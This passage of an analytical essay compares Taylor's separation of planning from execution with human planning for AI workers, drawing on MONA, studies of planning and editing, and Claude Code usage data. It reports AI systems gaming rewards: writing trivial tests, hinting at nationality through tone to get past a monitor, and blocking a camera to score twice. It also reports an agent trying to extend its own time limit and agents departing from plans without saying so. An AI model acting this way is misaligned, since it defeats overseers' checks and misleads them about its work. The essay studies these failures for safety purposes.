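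Now suppose the machinist makes one half of a part and a second machinist, who favors yet another method, makes the other half. If each follows his own method, the halves may not fit. If the manager expects the resulting loss to exceed 0.12 per machinist, she should impose one method after all and accept that both will put less effort into it. Van den Steen showed that firms generally face this tradeoff between motivation and coordination. Hiring people who already agree reduces it but has drawbacks.

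The loss of effort in this example is purely motivational. It would remain even if the manager knew everything the machinist knew, but a perfectly willing machinist would work just as hard on a method he thought was wrong. As with Aghion and Tirole's engineer, this reason to delegate disappears if effort doesn't depend on who decides. It becomes a reason not to delegate if extra effort can make up for a bad decision, because a worker who doubts the plan will then work harder.

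### Sorting the alleged costs

Critics of separation alleged ten costs, which sort as follows:

| Alleged cost | Source | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Planners decide badly because local knowledge is missing or late | Informational, and planner capacity when nobody has time to use a report | Fairly strong for managers, thin for shop-floor workers |
| 2. Instructions leave out skills that workers can't describe | Informational | Good that it happens, weak on how much it costs |
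| 3. Work slows when workers do only what the plan says | Mixed | Good that it happens, but workers choose the most damaging cases |
| 4. Workers wait for someone to deal with the unexpected | Planner capacity, and informational when a better-informed planner could have foreseen the problem | Moderate |
| 5. Workers' ideas don't reach the standard method | Mixed | Good that workers hide ideas, weak on how many good ones are lost |
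| 6. The organization is slow to change | Informational and planner capacity | Weak, because machinery and sales also matter |
| 7. Workers lose the ability to plan or notice a bad plan | Informational, since nobody acquires the knowledge | Moderate for machine faults, weak elsewhere |
| 8. Workers become easier to replace and lose bargaining power | None of these, since the employer gains what workers lose | Good that it happens, though some laborers gained |
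| 9. Managers keep separation for the sake of control | Motivational, but the motive is the manager's | Good in the laboratory, suggestive in firms |
| 10. Workers get bored, hold back or quit | Motivational | Strong that they do, weak that separation is the cause |

Making workers more willing would do nothing about the ninth cost, because the reluctance is the manager's.

In most real organizations, existing data can't separate losses caused by knowledge reaching planners late from losses caused by planners having too much work. When procurement officers in Pakistan began buying without approval, they may have paid less because they knew the market or because they no longer had to wait. A firm could test which cause applies by hiring more people to approve decisions without changing who makes them. If the losses shrank, the planners had been short of time.

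It is also hard to tell how many ideas workers hide and how many they would share if asked. A firm could test this by promising one group of workers that no suggestion will lead to pay cuts or layoffs, and giving another group regular meetings with the planners but no promise. If the promise alone brought in more ideas, the workers had been hiding them. Boredom and quitting are even harder to trace to separating planning from execution, because employers who took planning away from workers often also changed the pace, the pay and the size of the task.

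## The dispute over keeping humans as planners for AI workers

Taylor wanted separate planners because he thought they would know more than the machinist. People who want humans to plan for AI workers fear that an AI system could learn a long plan that does harm but scores well, and that nobody would understand the plan well enough to notice. Unlike Taylor's reason, this one would hold even if the AI worker were the better planner. Their opponents point out that AI workers can now complete software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more, and argue that a person who insists on planning each step slows the work and makes the result worse.

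### Why short steps might be safer

Developers train many AI agents by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior earns a reward. The reward is a rough measure of what the developers want, so an agent can learn "reward hacking", which means earning a high reward in a way the developers would reject if they understood it. At the company that is moving its records to a new database, an AI worker that writes both the conversion code and its tests could learn to write tests that almost any code would pass. A person who checks the tests one at a time would find nothing wrong, because each test is correct.

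A myopic agent lacks this incentive, because its training doesn't reward it for the later benefits of the easy tests. Having a person make the plan adds a second protection, because a colleague can read and correct the plan before work starts, and the planner can stop after any subgoal.

A company can easily assign short subgoals to a model whose developers trained it on long projects. The model may still have learned habits that are useful only over a long project. Short subgoals limit how far it can act on those habits before somebody checks its work, but they don't remove the habits.

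### MONA

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested a way to train agents that are myopic but still useful. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. An overseer judges how much each step will help with the rest of the task, and that judgment replaces the later rewards:

- Ordinary reinforcement learning: reward for this step + expected rewards from all later steps
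- MONA: reward for this step + the overseer's approval of this step

The agent can still learn steps that pay off much later, but only if the overseer can see why they would.

Suppose an agent earns 1 point for writing correct tests, whether thorough or trivial, and then up to 1 more point in proportion to the share of those tests its code passes. Its code passes 60 percent of thorough tests and all trivial ones. Ordinary training counts the points from both steps, so trivial tests earn 2 points and thorough ones earn 1.6. MONA credits the test-writing step with 1 point either way, so the agent has no reason to prefer trivial tests. If the overseer adds 0.3 points for tests that cover unusual cases, the agent learns to write thorough ones.

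The first experiment was much like this. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, wrote tests and then code for short programming problems. After ordinary training, it wrote trivial tests, and its code did poorly on better tests that the researchers had held back. With MONA training, it earned less reward, but its code did better on the held-back tests.

In the second experiment, the same model reviewed invented loan applications. It had to rewrite each one without the applicant's nationality, then decide from that version alone. By design, nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow did so only 70 percent of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. Ordinary training taught the model to get past the monitor by hinting at nationality through its tone. In one pair of applications, it described the same finances more doubtfully for an English woman than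 for a Welsh one, and its decisions depended on such hints. With MONA, it scored about as well as possible without using nationality.

In the third experiment, Camera Dropbox, an agent on a small grid was supposed to push one block into a hole, and a camera ended the game when it detected the block going in. Under ordinary training, the agent learned to obstruct the camera with one block so that it could score twice, but with MONA it didn't.

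Both methods used the same feedback in each experiment, so a better-informed overseer does not explain MONA's advantage. But the protection depends on where the approval comes from. When the researchers based approval on how the loan review turned out after a fixed copy of the model finished the task, the agent began hiding nationality in its summaries again. A company that trained its AI workers on whether finished projects succeeded would probably bring back the same incentive, even if a person had set every subgoal.

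MONA also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing code that just looks up the expected answer to each test, so the steps have to be small enough for the overseer to judge. An agent trained this way gives up good plans along with bad ones if the overseer can't follow them. For example, an overseer would probably not have approved Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players first took the move for a blunder and later thought it brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because they thought developers could still detect and fix those systems' failures.

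Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reproduced part of this work in March 2026 and tried replacing the overseer's perfect judgment with a learned one:

| Training | Agent blocked the camera and scored twice | Agent did the intended task |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, perfect approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, best learned overseer | 0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from data that the original researchers had released, so they confirm what those researchers reported but are not a new test. Heath trained the agent in the third row for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work. An agent that has learned almost nothing performs badly and can't cheat, so the large loss of performance in that row may not be the result of making the agent safe. This leaves open whether a realistic overseer, without the perfect judgment assumed in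 the second row, would preserve both safety and performance.

### Copying animal pictures

Supporters of human planning also have some evidence that it improves the work. *Why Human Guidance Matters in Collaborative Vibe Coding* (Hu, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026) reports 18 experiments on "vibe coding", in which someone tells an AI system in ordinary language what to build. In the narrow task it used, an instructor looked at a picture of an animal and told OpenAI's GPT-5 how to change the code that drew a copy of it. A selector then chose either the new version or the previous one as the starting point for the next round. After 15 rounds, other people rated how closely the copies resembled the originals.

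When GPT-5 also served as instructor and selector, its first copies were about as good as those that people directed. Then the human-led copies improved by 23 percent, while the AI-led ones got worse. Average ratings over the last three rounds were:

| Instructor | Selector | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 2.70 |
| Human | GPT-5 | 2.88 |
| GPT-5 | Human | 2.27 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 1.68 |
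| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.25 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 1.81 |

The top two ratings are too close to tell apart, so people mattered mainly as instructors. They wrote about 18 words at a time and usually named one thing to fix, while GPT-5 averaged 755 words and described the whole animal in detail. Limiting GPT-5 to 30 words didn't help, so the problem seems to have been its choice of what to change next, which is a planner's job.

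The task favored people, since the aim was to produce something that looked right to people and there was no test to run. Hu and colleagues' word "collapse" fits GPT-5 better than the other two models, whose copies neither improved nor clearly declined. All three models date from 2025, and the gap between human and AI planners was smallest with Claude. Every version also separated planning from execution. GPT-5 as instructor wrote instructions for GPT-5 as coder, so the study compares human planners with AI planners and doesn't show what happens when one AI worker both plans and does a job.

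### The case for handing over the plan

AI workers can complete increasingly long tasks. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an account of AI's role in the company's research, in March 2024 its Claude models could complete software tasks that take people about four minutes. A year later they could complete tasks that take an hour and a half, and a year after that, 12 hours. The evaluator METR found that another model, Claude Mythos Preview, could complete tasks that take people at least 16 hours, close to the limit of what its tests could measure. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that measuring the newest public models was becoming even harder.

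If a person must set a new subgoal every half hour, a 16-hour task needs 32 subgoals. The person has to understand the state of the work each time, and the AI worker can't reorganize the job when it discovers at step 5 that the plan for step 12 is a mistake.

The most striking example in Anthropic's account involves an open problem in AI safety, how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23 percent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. A group of Claude agents that designed their own experiments closed 97 percent, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. People still chose the problem and the scoring rule, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models. The agents also worked far more hours than the researchers, so the comparison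 doesn't isolate the quality of their plans.

Anthropic also looked at 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn. It showed models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred the model's suggestion to the researcher's in 51 percent of cases for the best November 2025 model and 64 percent for an April 2026 model. The results show improvement at the kind of decision that GPT-5 made poorly in the animal study, but because Anthropic picked moments when the human had chosen badly, they don't show that the model plans better in general. Anthropic still sees a large gap in judgment about which goals to pursue.

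Some practitioners think detailed plans do harm. Kellogg, in *Plan Mode Is A Trap*, describes 10 to 15 job candidates building a small web app with AI tools. The longer they planned, the longer the app took to build and the more complicated the work became. He advises giving the agent a goal, some constraints and the background it lacks, which is close to a mission order. His sample is small, and candidates who were already confused may have planned more. The candidates also planned with an AI system that kept proposing sophisticated technology, so his complaint is partly about AI planning.

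### Who plans in practice

The best data on current practice come from Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, between October 2025 and April 2026. People made about 70 percent of the planning decisions but only 20 percent of the execution decisions. Anthropic counts choosing an approach as planning, and choosing which files to change and which commands to run as execution. Taylor would have given all of these choices to the planning department, so by his standard Claude was already doing a good deal of the planning.

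People who knew the subject succeeded more often with the agent. Sessions with apparent novices reached a verified success 15 percent of the time, compared with 28 to 33 percent for users with at least intermediate knowledge. The gap remained when similar kinds of work were compared, though Claude itself judged both the users' expertise and the outcomes. The study also excluded the many jobs that run with no person in the conversation, where people presumably decide less.

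In August 2026 Anthropic stopped asking most Claude Code users to approve each action. A classifier, a separate automated check, now blocks risky actions and lets the rest proceed. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains that the company made the change because users approved 97 percent of requests, probably often without reading them. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, people stopped 13.6 percent of clearly dangerous commands and the classifier stopped 89 percent. After 50 or more requests, people stopped only about 5 percent. The testers may have been careless because they were not working on their own projects, and Anthropic benefits when people let its agent run longer, but the difference is too large to dismiss. Teams that adopted the new mode also submitted about 25 percent more code changes, though keener users may have adopted it first.

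However, users rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude showed them. Some of those rejections must reflect taste, but people evidently read plans more critically than repeated requests to run commands. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to make AI workers safe by having a person approve very small steps. MONA partly avoids this problem because its overseer gives approval during training, when there is time for careful review and another AI system can help.

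In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Led" means that a person gives a high-level instruction and supervises while Claude does most of the work. Claude did none of the measured work entirely on its own. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, says the estimate rests on about 15,000 tasks from company records and that Claude models rated how automated each one was. Its figures also suggest how thin human supervision can be. Monitoring systems flag about 100,000 transcripts a week for a further check, and about 50 of those reach a person.

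In an outside assessment in November, METR was more cautious about how much Claude can do alone. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal data, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to a summary by Globaia, METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did before late 2025, mainly because AI helps its researchers. AI could not yet make major contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model.

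### How much safety for how much performance

Both sides could accept the same rule and still disagree about the numbers. Let V be the value of a project and c the share of that value lost by having a person plan it. Let L be the loss if the AI worker carries out a harmful plan and d the amount by which human planning lowers the chance of that. Human planning is worthwhile if

d × L > c × V.

Suppose human planning costs 20 percent of the value of a $100,000 project, or $20,000. If the worst likely outcome is a $1 million data loss, human planning has to lower the probability of that loss by at least two percentage points to justify its cost. If the AI worker could do $1 billion of damage, a reduction of 0.002 percentage points is enough.

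The value of c was negative for the animal pictures, where human direction improved the work, but it may be large for research that an AI system can run and score by itself. There is hardly any evidence on d. The clearest figures, 91.5 percent and zero, come from a four-by-four grid with a perfect overseer. Nobody has measured how often deployed AI workers would follow a harmful long plan that a human planner would have prevented.

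A compromise is to have the AI worker propose a plan and a person approve it. This should take the person less effort, since judging a plan is usually easier than making one. People reject some plans in Claude Code, which suggests that they take the review seriously. Approval protects least against plans with flaws that are hard to see, which were the original worry.

Both c and d probably rise as AI workers improve. A worker that could find the equivalent of Move 37 loses more by following a human plan, but is also better able to find a plan whose harm nobody recognizes. When Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on current systems, the best Claude models could handle tasks of roughly an hour and a half. Their advice may now be out of date for the most capable systems.

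## Which costs carry over to human planners and AI workers

Critics of separation alleged ten costs, all concerning human workers. The table gives a verdict on whether each applies when a person sets the subgoals and AI workers carry them out. Almost no studies compare that arrangement with one in which the same AI worker plans for itself, so most of the verdicts rest at least partly on inference.

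| Alleged cost | With AI workers | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Planners lack local knowledge or get it late | Persists, but much of it becomes reading time | Inference, with some usage data |
| Instructions leave out skills that workers can't describe | Changes form, because the planner has trouble describing what she wants | Inference, with some usage data |
| Work slows when workers do only what the plan says | Changes form, because an AI worker may follow a bad plan without any grievance | Experiments, one with an old model |
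| Workers wait for someone to deal with the unexpected | Grows as workers get faster | Arithmetic |
| Workers' ideas don't reach the standard method | Probably shrinks | Inference |
| The organization is slow to change | Shrinks, but habits from training remain | Inference, with one experiment |
| Workers lose the ability to plan or notice a bad plan | Spreads to the planner, who may lose touch with the work | Inference, with some usage data |
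| Workers lose bargaining power | Disappears, so far as is known | Inference |
| Managers keep separation for the sake of control | Persists | Experiments on people delegating to people |
| Workers get bored, hold back or quit | Disappears, so far as is known, but AI workers can satisfy a measure without doing the task | Inference for the first part, experiments for the second |

### Boredom, pay and control

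As far as is known, an AI worker doesn't do worse work because someone else planned the task or because it has already converted forty similar tables. It has no piece rate to protect and can't leave for a better job. If its effort doesn't depend on who decides, Aghion and Tirole's initiative argument gives a planner no reason to delegate to it. The remaining arguments for delegation concern information and delay.

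But a trained system can satisfy a measure without doing the task, as the MONA experiments showed. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2025) describes a related case involving The AI Scientist, an AI agent that runs experiments and writes papers about them. When some of its experiments exceeded the researchers' time limit, it tried to extend the limit in the code instead of making the experiments run faster. This is a little like what the machinists did when they fooled the time-study men, but a promise never to cut piece rates might have won the machinists over. With an AI agent, the researchers have to put the time limit out of its reach or change what its training rewards.

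AI workers also have no known interest in pay or conditions, so they have no bargaining power to lose. The people who used to do the work may well lose bargaining power, but they would lose it whoever did the planning. Handing the planning to AI systems as well would put the human planners in the same position.

The liking for control carries over because the planner is still a person. The principals in the Zurich experiment gave up money to keep the right to decide, and there is no obvious reason they would behave differently with an AI system. They might be even less willing to delegate, since Reid and colleagues point out that an AI worker isn't accountable for its mistakes. That is a sensible reason to keep a decision, so an outsider may struggle to tell whether a company keeps human planners for safety or because its managers like planning.

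### What the worker sees and the planner doesn't

Suppose an AI worker is converting the customer table for the company moving its records to a new database, and it finds that 3 percent of customers have two account numbers. The person who set the subgoal assumed each customer had one and has planned the next five tables on that basis. She is in the same position as the clerk who wrote an instruction card for an ordinary forging when the real one was hard at one end.

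One large difference is that the AI worker leaves a nearly complete record of the files it opened, the commands it ran and the errors it got, whereas the machinist's knowledge was in his head and hands. Storing and sending this record takes almost no effort, which seems to answer much of Hayek's objection to central planning.

However, somebody still has to read the record. In the Claude Code sessions that Anthropic studied, each instruction set off an average of about ten actions and 2,400 words of output. At 240 words a minute, that takes ten minutes to read, and code usually takes longer than prose. The most expert users got about 3,200 words per instruction. Complete logs can therefore give planners much of the knowledge they would otherwise lack, but planners have to spend time reading them.

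She could ask for a summary, but whoever writes it has to guess what she needs to know. The summary might reduce the customers with two account numbers to "minor duplicates resolved". Hayek made the same complaint about statistics, and it also applies when an AI system compiles them.

Skill that people can't put into words causes a different problem. A planner doesn't need to describe how an AI worker writes code if the subgoal leaves the method open. She may have more trouble describing what she wants, or remembering to mention things that everyone in her office knows. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) offers some evidence of this. People most often interrupted Claude Code to supply missing technical context or corrections, which accounted for 32 percent of interruptions. The planner and the worker therefore both have local knowledge, and a subgoal can fail because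 the planner left out some of hers.

### How many workers one planner can supply

Suppose the planner needs 6 minutes to check a result and set the next subgoal, and an AI worker needs 30 minutes to complete it. Each worker then needs her for 6 minutes out of every 36, so she can keep six workers supplied. If the worker needs only 3 minutes, it needs her for 6 minutes out of every 9, and she can supply only one and a half. In general,

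number of workers = 1 + (worker's minutes ÷ planner's minutes).

| Worker's time per subgoal | Workers one planner can supply | Subgoals per hour with one worker | Subgoals per hour with as many workers as she can supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 6 | 1.7 | 10 |
| 3 minutes | 1.5 | 6.7 | 10 |

When the planner has one worker, making it ten times as fast only quadruples its output. A full team gets no more done with faster workers, because the planner still gets through ten subgoals an hour. If she also spends ten minutes reading each record, she can keep about three of the slower workers busy instead of six. These figures are optimistic because they assume that no two workers finish at the same time.

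Three minutes is a realistic working time for an AI worker. In early 2026, according to Anthropic, Claude Code worked for a median of about 45 seconds between a person's instruction and its next stop, although about one stretch in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes. Many of the short stretches presumably came from small requests that nobody spent six minutes planning.

The planner could set larger subgoals, but then the AI worker does more before anyone checks it. She could prepare several subgoals in advance, if none depends on the result of the one before. Or she could check less. Among businesses that build their own agents on Claude, Anthropic found some human involvement in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks and 67 percent on highly complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving every action becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. If so, people are supervising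 complex tasks less closely, even though mistakes in them may be harder to spot.

### An andon cord for AI workers

An AI worker that stops to ask a question is doing something similar to a Toyota worker pulling the cord. Anthropic trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as it did on the simplest ones, and it stopped itself more often than people interrupted it.

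In 35 percent of the stops, the AI worker offered the person a choice between approaches. In another 21 percent it asked for diagnostic information or test results, in 13 percent it asked the person to clarify a vague request, and in 12 percent it lacked a password or other access. So in nearly half of the stops, the AI worker needed something that the person probably had. Claude itself classified the reasons, using a sample of 500,000 completed stretches of work.

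These figures don't measure whether Claude stopped at the right moments. Anthropic acknowledges that some questions may have been unnecessary and that other product features may have affected how often Claude asked. The count also leaves out cases where Claude should have asked but carried on. Like the number of cord pulls in a car plant, the number of questions means little unless it is compared with the defects found later.

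Unlike Toyota's workers, Claude has to judge whether a problem justifies asking for help. Some car workers feared irritating a supervisor, and Claude has no known reason to share that fear. But if its training rewarded finishing a job more than asking a good question, it could also learn to keep quiet.

Toyota's system also depended on a team leader having time to come over. The planner in the example can supply six workers with subgoals, which happens to be the number of workers NUMMI gave each team leader, but this takes all her time. If each worker also asks one question per subgoal and each answer takes her two minutes, she can supply fewer than five.

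Experienced users seem to adapt by watching Claude work instead of approving each action. Anthropic found that newer users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted Claude in about 9 percent of stretches of work, compared with 5 percent for beginners. They may have become better at noticing trouble, or they may have been giving Claude harder work.

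### Dividing a job among several workers

A planner with several AI workers also has to decide how to divide a job. The best evidence on this is *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), which tested 260 combinations of AI model, task and working arrangement. It compared a single agent with several kinds of group, all with similar computing budgets. In the centralized groups, an AI "orchestrator" divided the task, assigned the parts and combined the results.

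| Task | Single agent's score | Centralized group's score | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | +80.8% |
| Fixing software faults | 52.2% | 50.6% | −3.1% |
| Command-line work | 34.4% | 27.8% | −19.2% |
| Crafting objects in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | −50.3% |

Financial analysis divides well because one agent can read a company's filings while another follows the news about its regulators. Each step in crafting depends on the one before, so the work divides poorly. To make a wall out of diorite, a type of stone, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved six blocks into place and crafted the wall. A centralized group assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, although only the third job was necessary. Their messages used computing that a single agent could have put into the task. Groups whose agents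 worked separately, with no orchestrator, did even worse, scoring 70 percent below the single agent at crafting.

Central checking did limit errors. Kim and colleagues estimated from the agents' records that mistakes multiplied into extra work by a factor of 17.2 for the separate agents and 4.4 for the centralized groups. Failure rates differed much less. Across all the tasks, single agents failed 53 percent of the time, centralized groups 54 percent, and separate agents 63 percent, or about 1.2 times as often as single agents.

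The planner in these groups was an AI system, so the percentages can't be applied to human planners. A person might have seen at once that one agent could build the wall, and her planning would take her own time instead of the agents' computing budget. Whether the steps depend on one another probably matters for human planners too, since that is a feature of the task. But a human planner, unlike the study's groups, can give successive subgoals to one AI worker that remembers the earlier ones, which should avoid much of the loss from passing work between agents. She would also find the work easier to follow, since Anthropic says that dividing a job among several copies of Claude raises new questions about how users can understand and steer it.

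### What people did to the plans

Editing a plan drafted by an AI system takes a person less time than writing one, but the edits don't necessarily improve the plan. The clearest evidence comes from *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), an experiment with 248 people. An assistant running on GPT-3.5-turbo, a model several generations old, planned six simulated errands, such as booking flights and paying a credit card bill. About half of the participants could edit the plans before the assistant carried them out. The researchers then scored each plan from 1 to 5.

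Three of the original plans were perfect, and editing lowered their average scores to between 4.3 and 4.8. Of the three flawed plans, editing improved one from 2.0 to about 2.4, made one slightly worse and left the other about the same. The comparison is a little unfair to the editors, because they could not improve a perfect plan. But people had great difficulty recognizing the flawed plans. Among participants who could not edit, 79 to 97 percent said they trusted each flawed plan to produce a correct result.

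That is hard to reconcile with the fact that Claude Code's users reject 39 percent of plans. Those users were working on their own projects, whereas the participants were unfamiliar with the errands and earned an extra five pence for a good plan or a correct result. People probably read a plan more carefully when they know the work and have something to lose.

Stepping in while the assistant worked helped more consistently than editing the plan. When asked to arrange a trip to Japan, the assistant often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Of the participants who left everything to it, 6 percent got a correct result, compared with 23 percent of those who could correct its actions as it worked. The second group could react to an actual itinerary instead of having to foresee the mistake.

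In a smaller study, *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026), 13 people at an industrial research laboratory each corrected eight plans that they knew might be flawed. They used a basic editor for half the plans and had extra tools for splitting, merging and rewriting steps for the other half. Tasks took about eight minutes with either editor. Participants found the extra tools less tiring but got 33 of 52 answers right with them, compared with 37 of 52 with the basic editor, a difference too small to mean much. The study also had no group that left the plans alone, so it can't show whether editing was worth the time.

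Its most useful finding is that participants could make changes quickly but had to check that each change still fitted the other steps. As they got tired, they checked less and accepted answers that looked plausible. The sessions lasted between 70 minutes and just under three hours, much less than a working day. So a planner's boredom or fatigue can still spoil the work, even if the AI worker is affected by neither.

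In a separate test, the researchers asked an AI model to repair plans for solving math problems. When it could see and rewrite the whole plan, 84 percent of the repaired plans led to the right answer. When it saw only the part that needed changing, the figure was about 55 percent, rising to 66 percent when it could also see the rest for reference. An AI worker that sees only its own subgoal may have similar trouble fitting its work to the rest of the plan. The planner can reduce this problem by telling the worker the purpose and the neighboring steps, as a mission order does. In principle, this is compatible with a myopic agent, which can know about later steps without being rewarded for them.

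### Following a faulty plan

Human workers usually need a grievance before they work to rule, but an AI worker may follow a bad plan literally without one. In He and colleagues' 2025 experiment, one errand was to buy 10,000 euros and also sell 5,000 dollars. The assistant's plan put both transactions into a single step, and the software turned each step into a single action, so the assistant made only one of the transactions. Nobody who had to accept the plan got a correct result, and only 10 to 13 percent of those who could edit it did.

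Newer agents have more freedom to depart from a plan, and some of them do. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) examined 21,120 attempts by agents running on four models to fix software faults. The standard plan had four steps: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the fault, change the code and test the change. One model, Devstral-small, consistently followed the steps in order, while GPT-5 mini usually skipped reproducing the fault.

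Agents did better with the standard plan than with none, and better still when the researchers repeated it every five steps. But a bad plan was worse than no plan. Removing a step from the plan lowered success even for agents that usually skipped that step. Adding sensible steps, such as running the existing tests first, could also lower success if they didn't suit the way the model already worked.

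These agents neither carried out a plan exactly nor reliably corrected a bad one. An agent that departs from a bad plan without saying so can, as human workers often do, leave the planner believing the plan works unless she reads the log. However, the plans in the study were general procedures, and the researchers had spoiled some of them on purpose, so the study doesn't show how often an agent would carry out a specific wrong subgoal.

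Much probably depends on whether the AI worker knows enough to recognize the planner's mistake. Suppose the planner tells it to give every customer one account number. It could merge the double accounts as instructed, keep them separate against instructions, or stop and ask. Merging them would pass any test based on the plan, and the company might not discover the mistake until a customer received somebody else's bill. An AI worker that knew the purpose was to preserve every account would have a reason to stop and ask.

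Changing the plan should be easier than it was at Ford. A planner can give every AI worker a new method in one message, without replacing machinery or retraining anyone. But Liu and colleagues found trouble with added steps, which suggests that habits from training will still interfere with some changes.

Good ideas should also spread more easily, because an AI worker has no known reason to hide a faster method. But it may not remember the method the next day, so someone has to write it down. A planner who never reads the logs could lose as many ideas as a manager whose workers hide theirs.

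### Who still knows the work

Taylor's planners had at least studied the work closely. A person who plans for AI workers may have done the work herself, but her successor might not have. Reid and colleagues warn that supervisors can lose skills they no longer use, and that companies may stop producing experts if they automate the junior jobs where people learn. In their example, a project manager judges an AI agent's technical design by its cost and schedule because she lacks the engineering background to judge its security.

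Anthropic's data suggest that knowing the subject helps people direct an AI worker, so losing that knowledge would matter. Among Claude Code sessions that ran into trouble, 4 percent of those with apparent novices still reached a verified success, compared with 15 percent of those with experts. Novices also gave up without producing any code in 19 percent of troubled sessions, compared with 5 to 7 percent for everyone else. It is not yet known whether planners will lose their knowledge of the subject.

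AI workers may not catch a planner's mistakes. In a shop with forty machinists, one of them might have seen a similar mistake at an earlier job and spoken up. Forty AI workers running on the same model are likely to have the same blind spots, a problem that Reid and colleagues call "monoculture collapse". A company could use different models, or have its planners do some of the work themselves. The second option would reduce output every week, and the company might not see the benefit until a plan went badly wrong.
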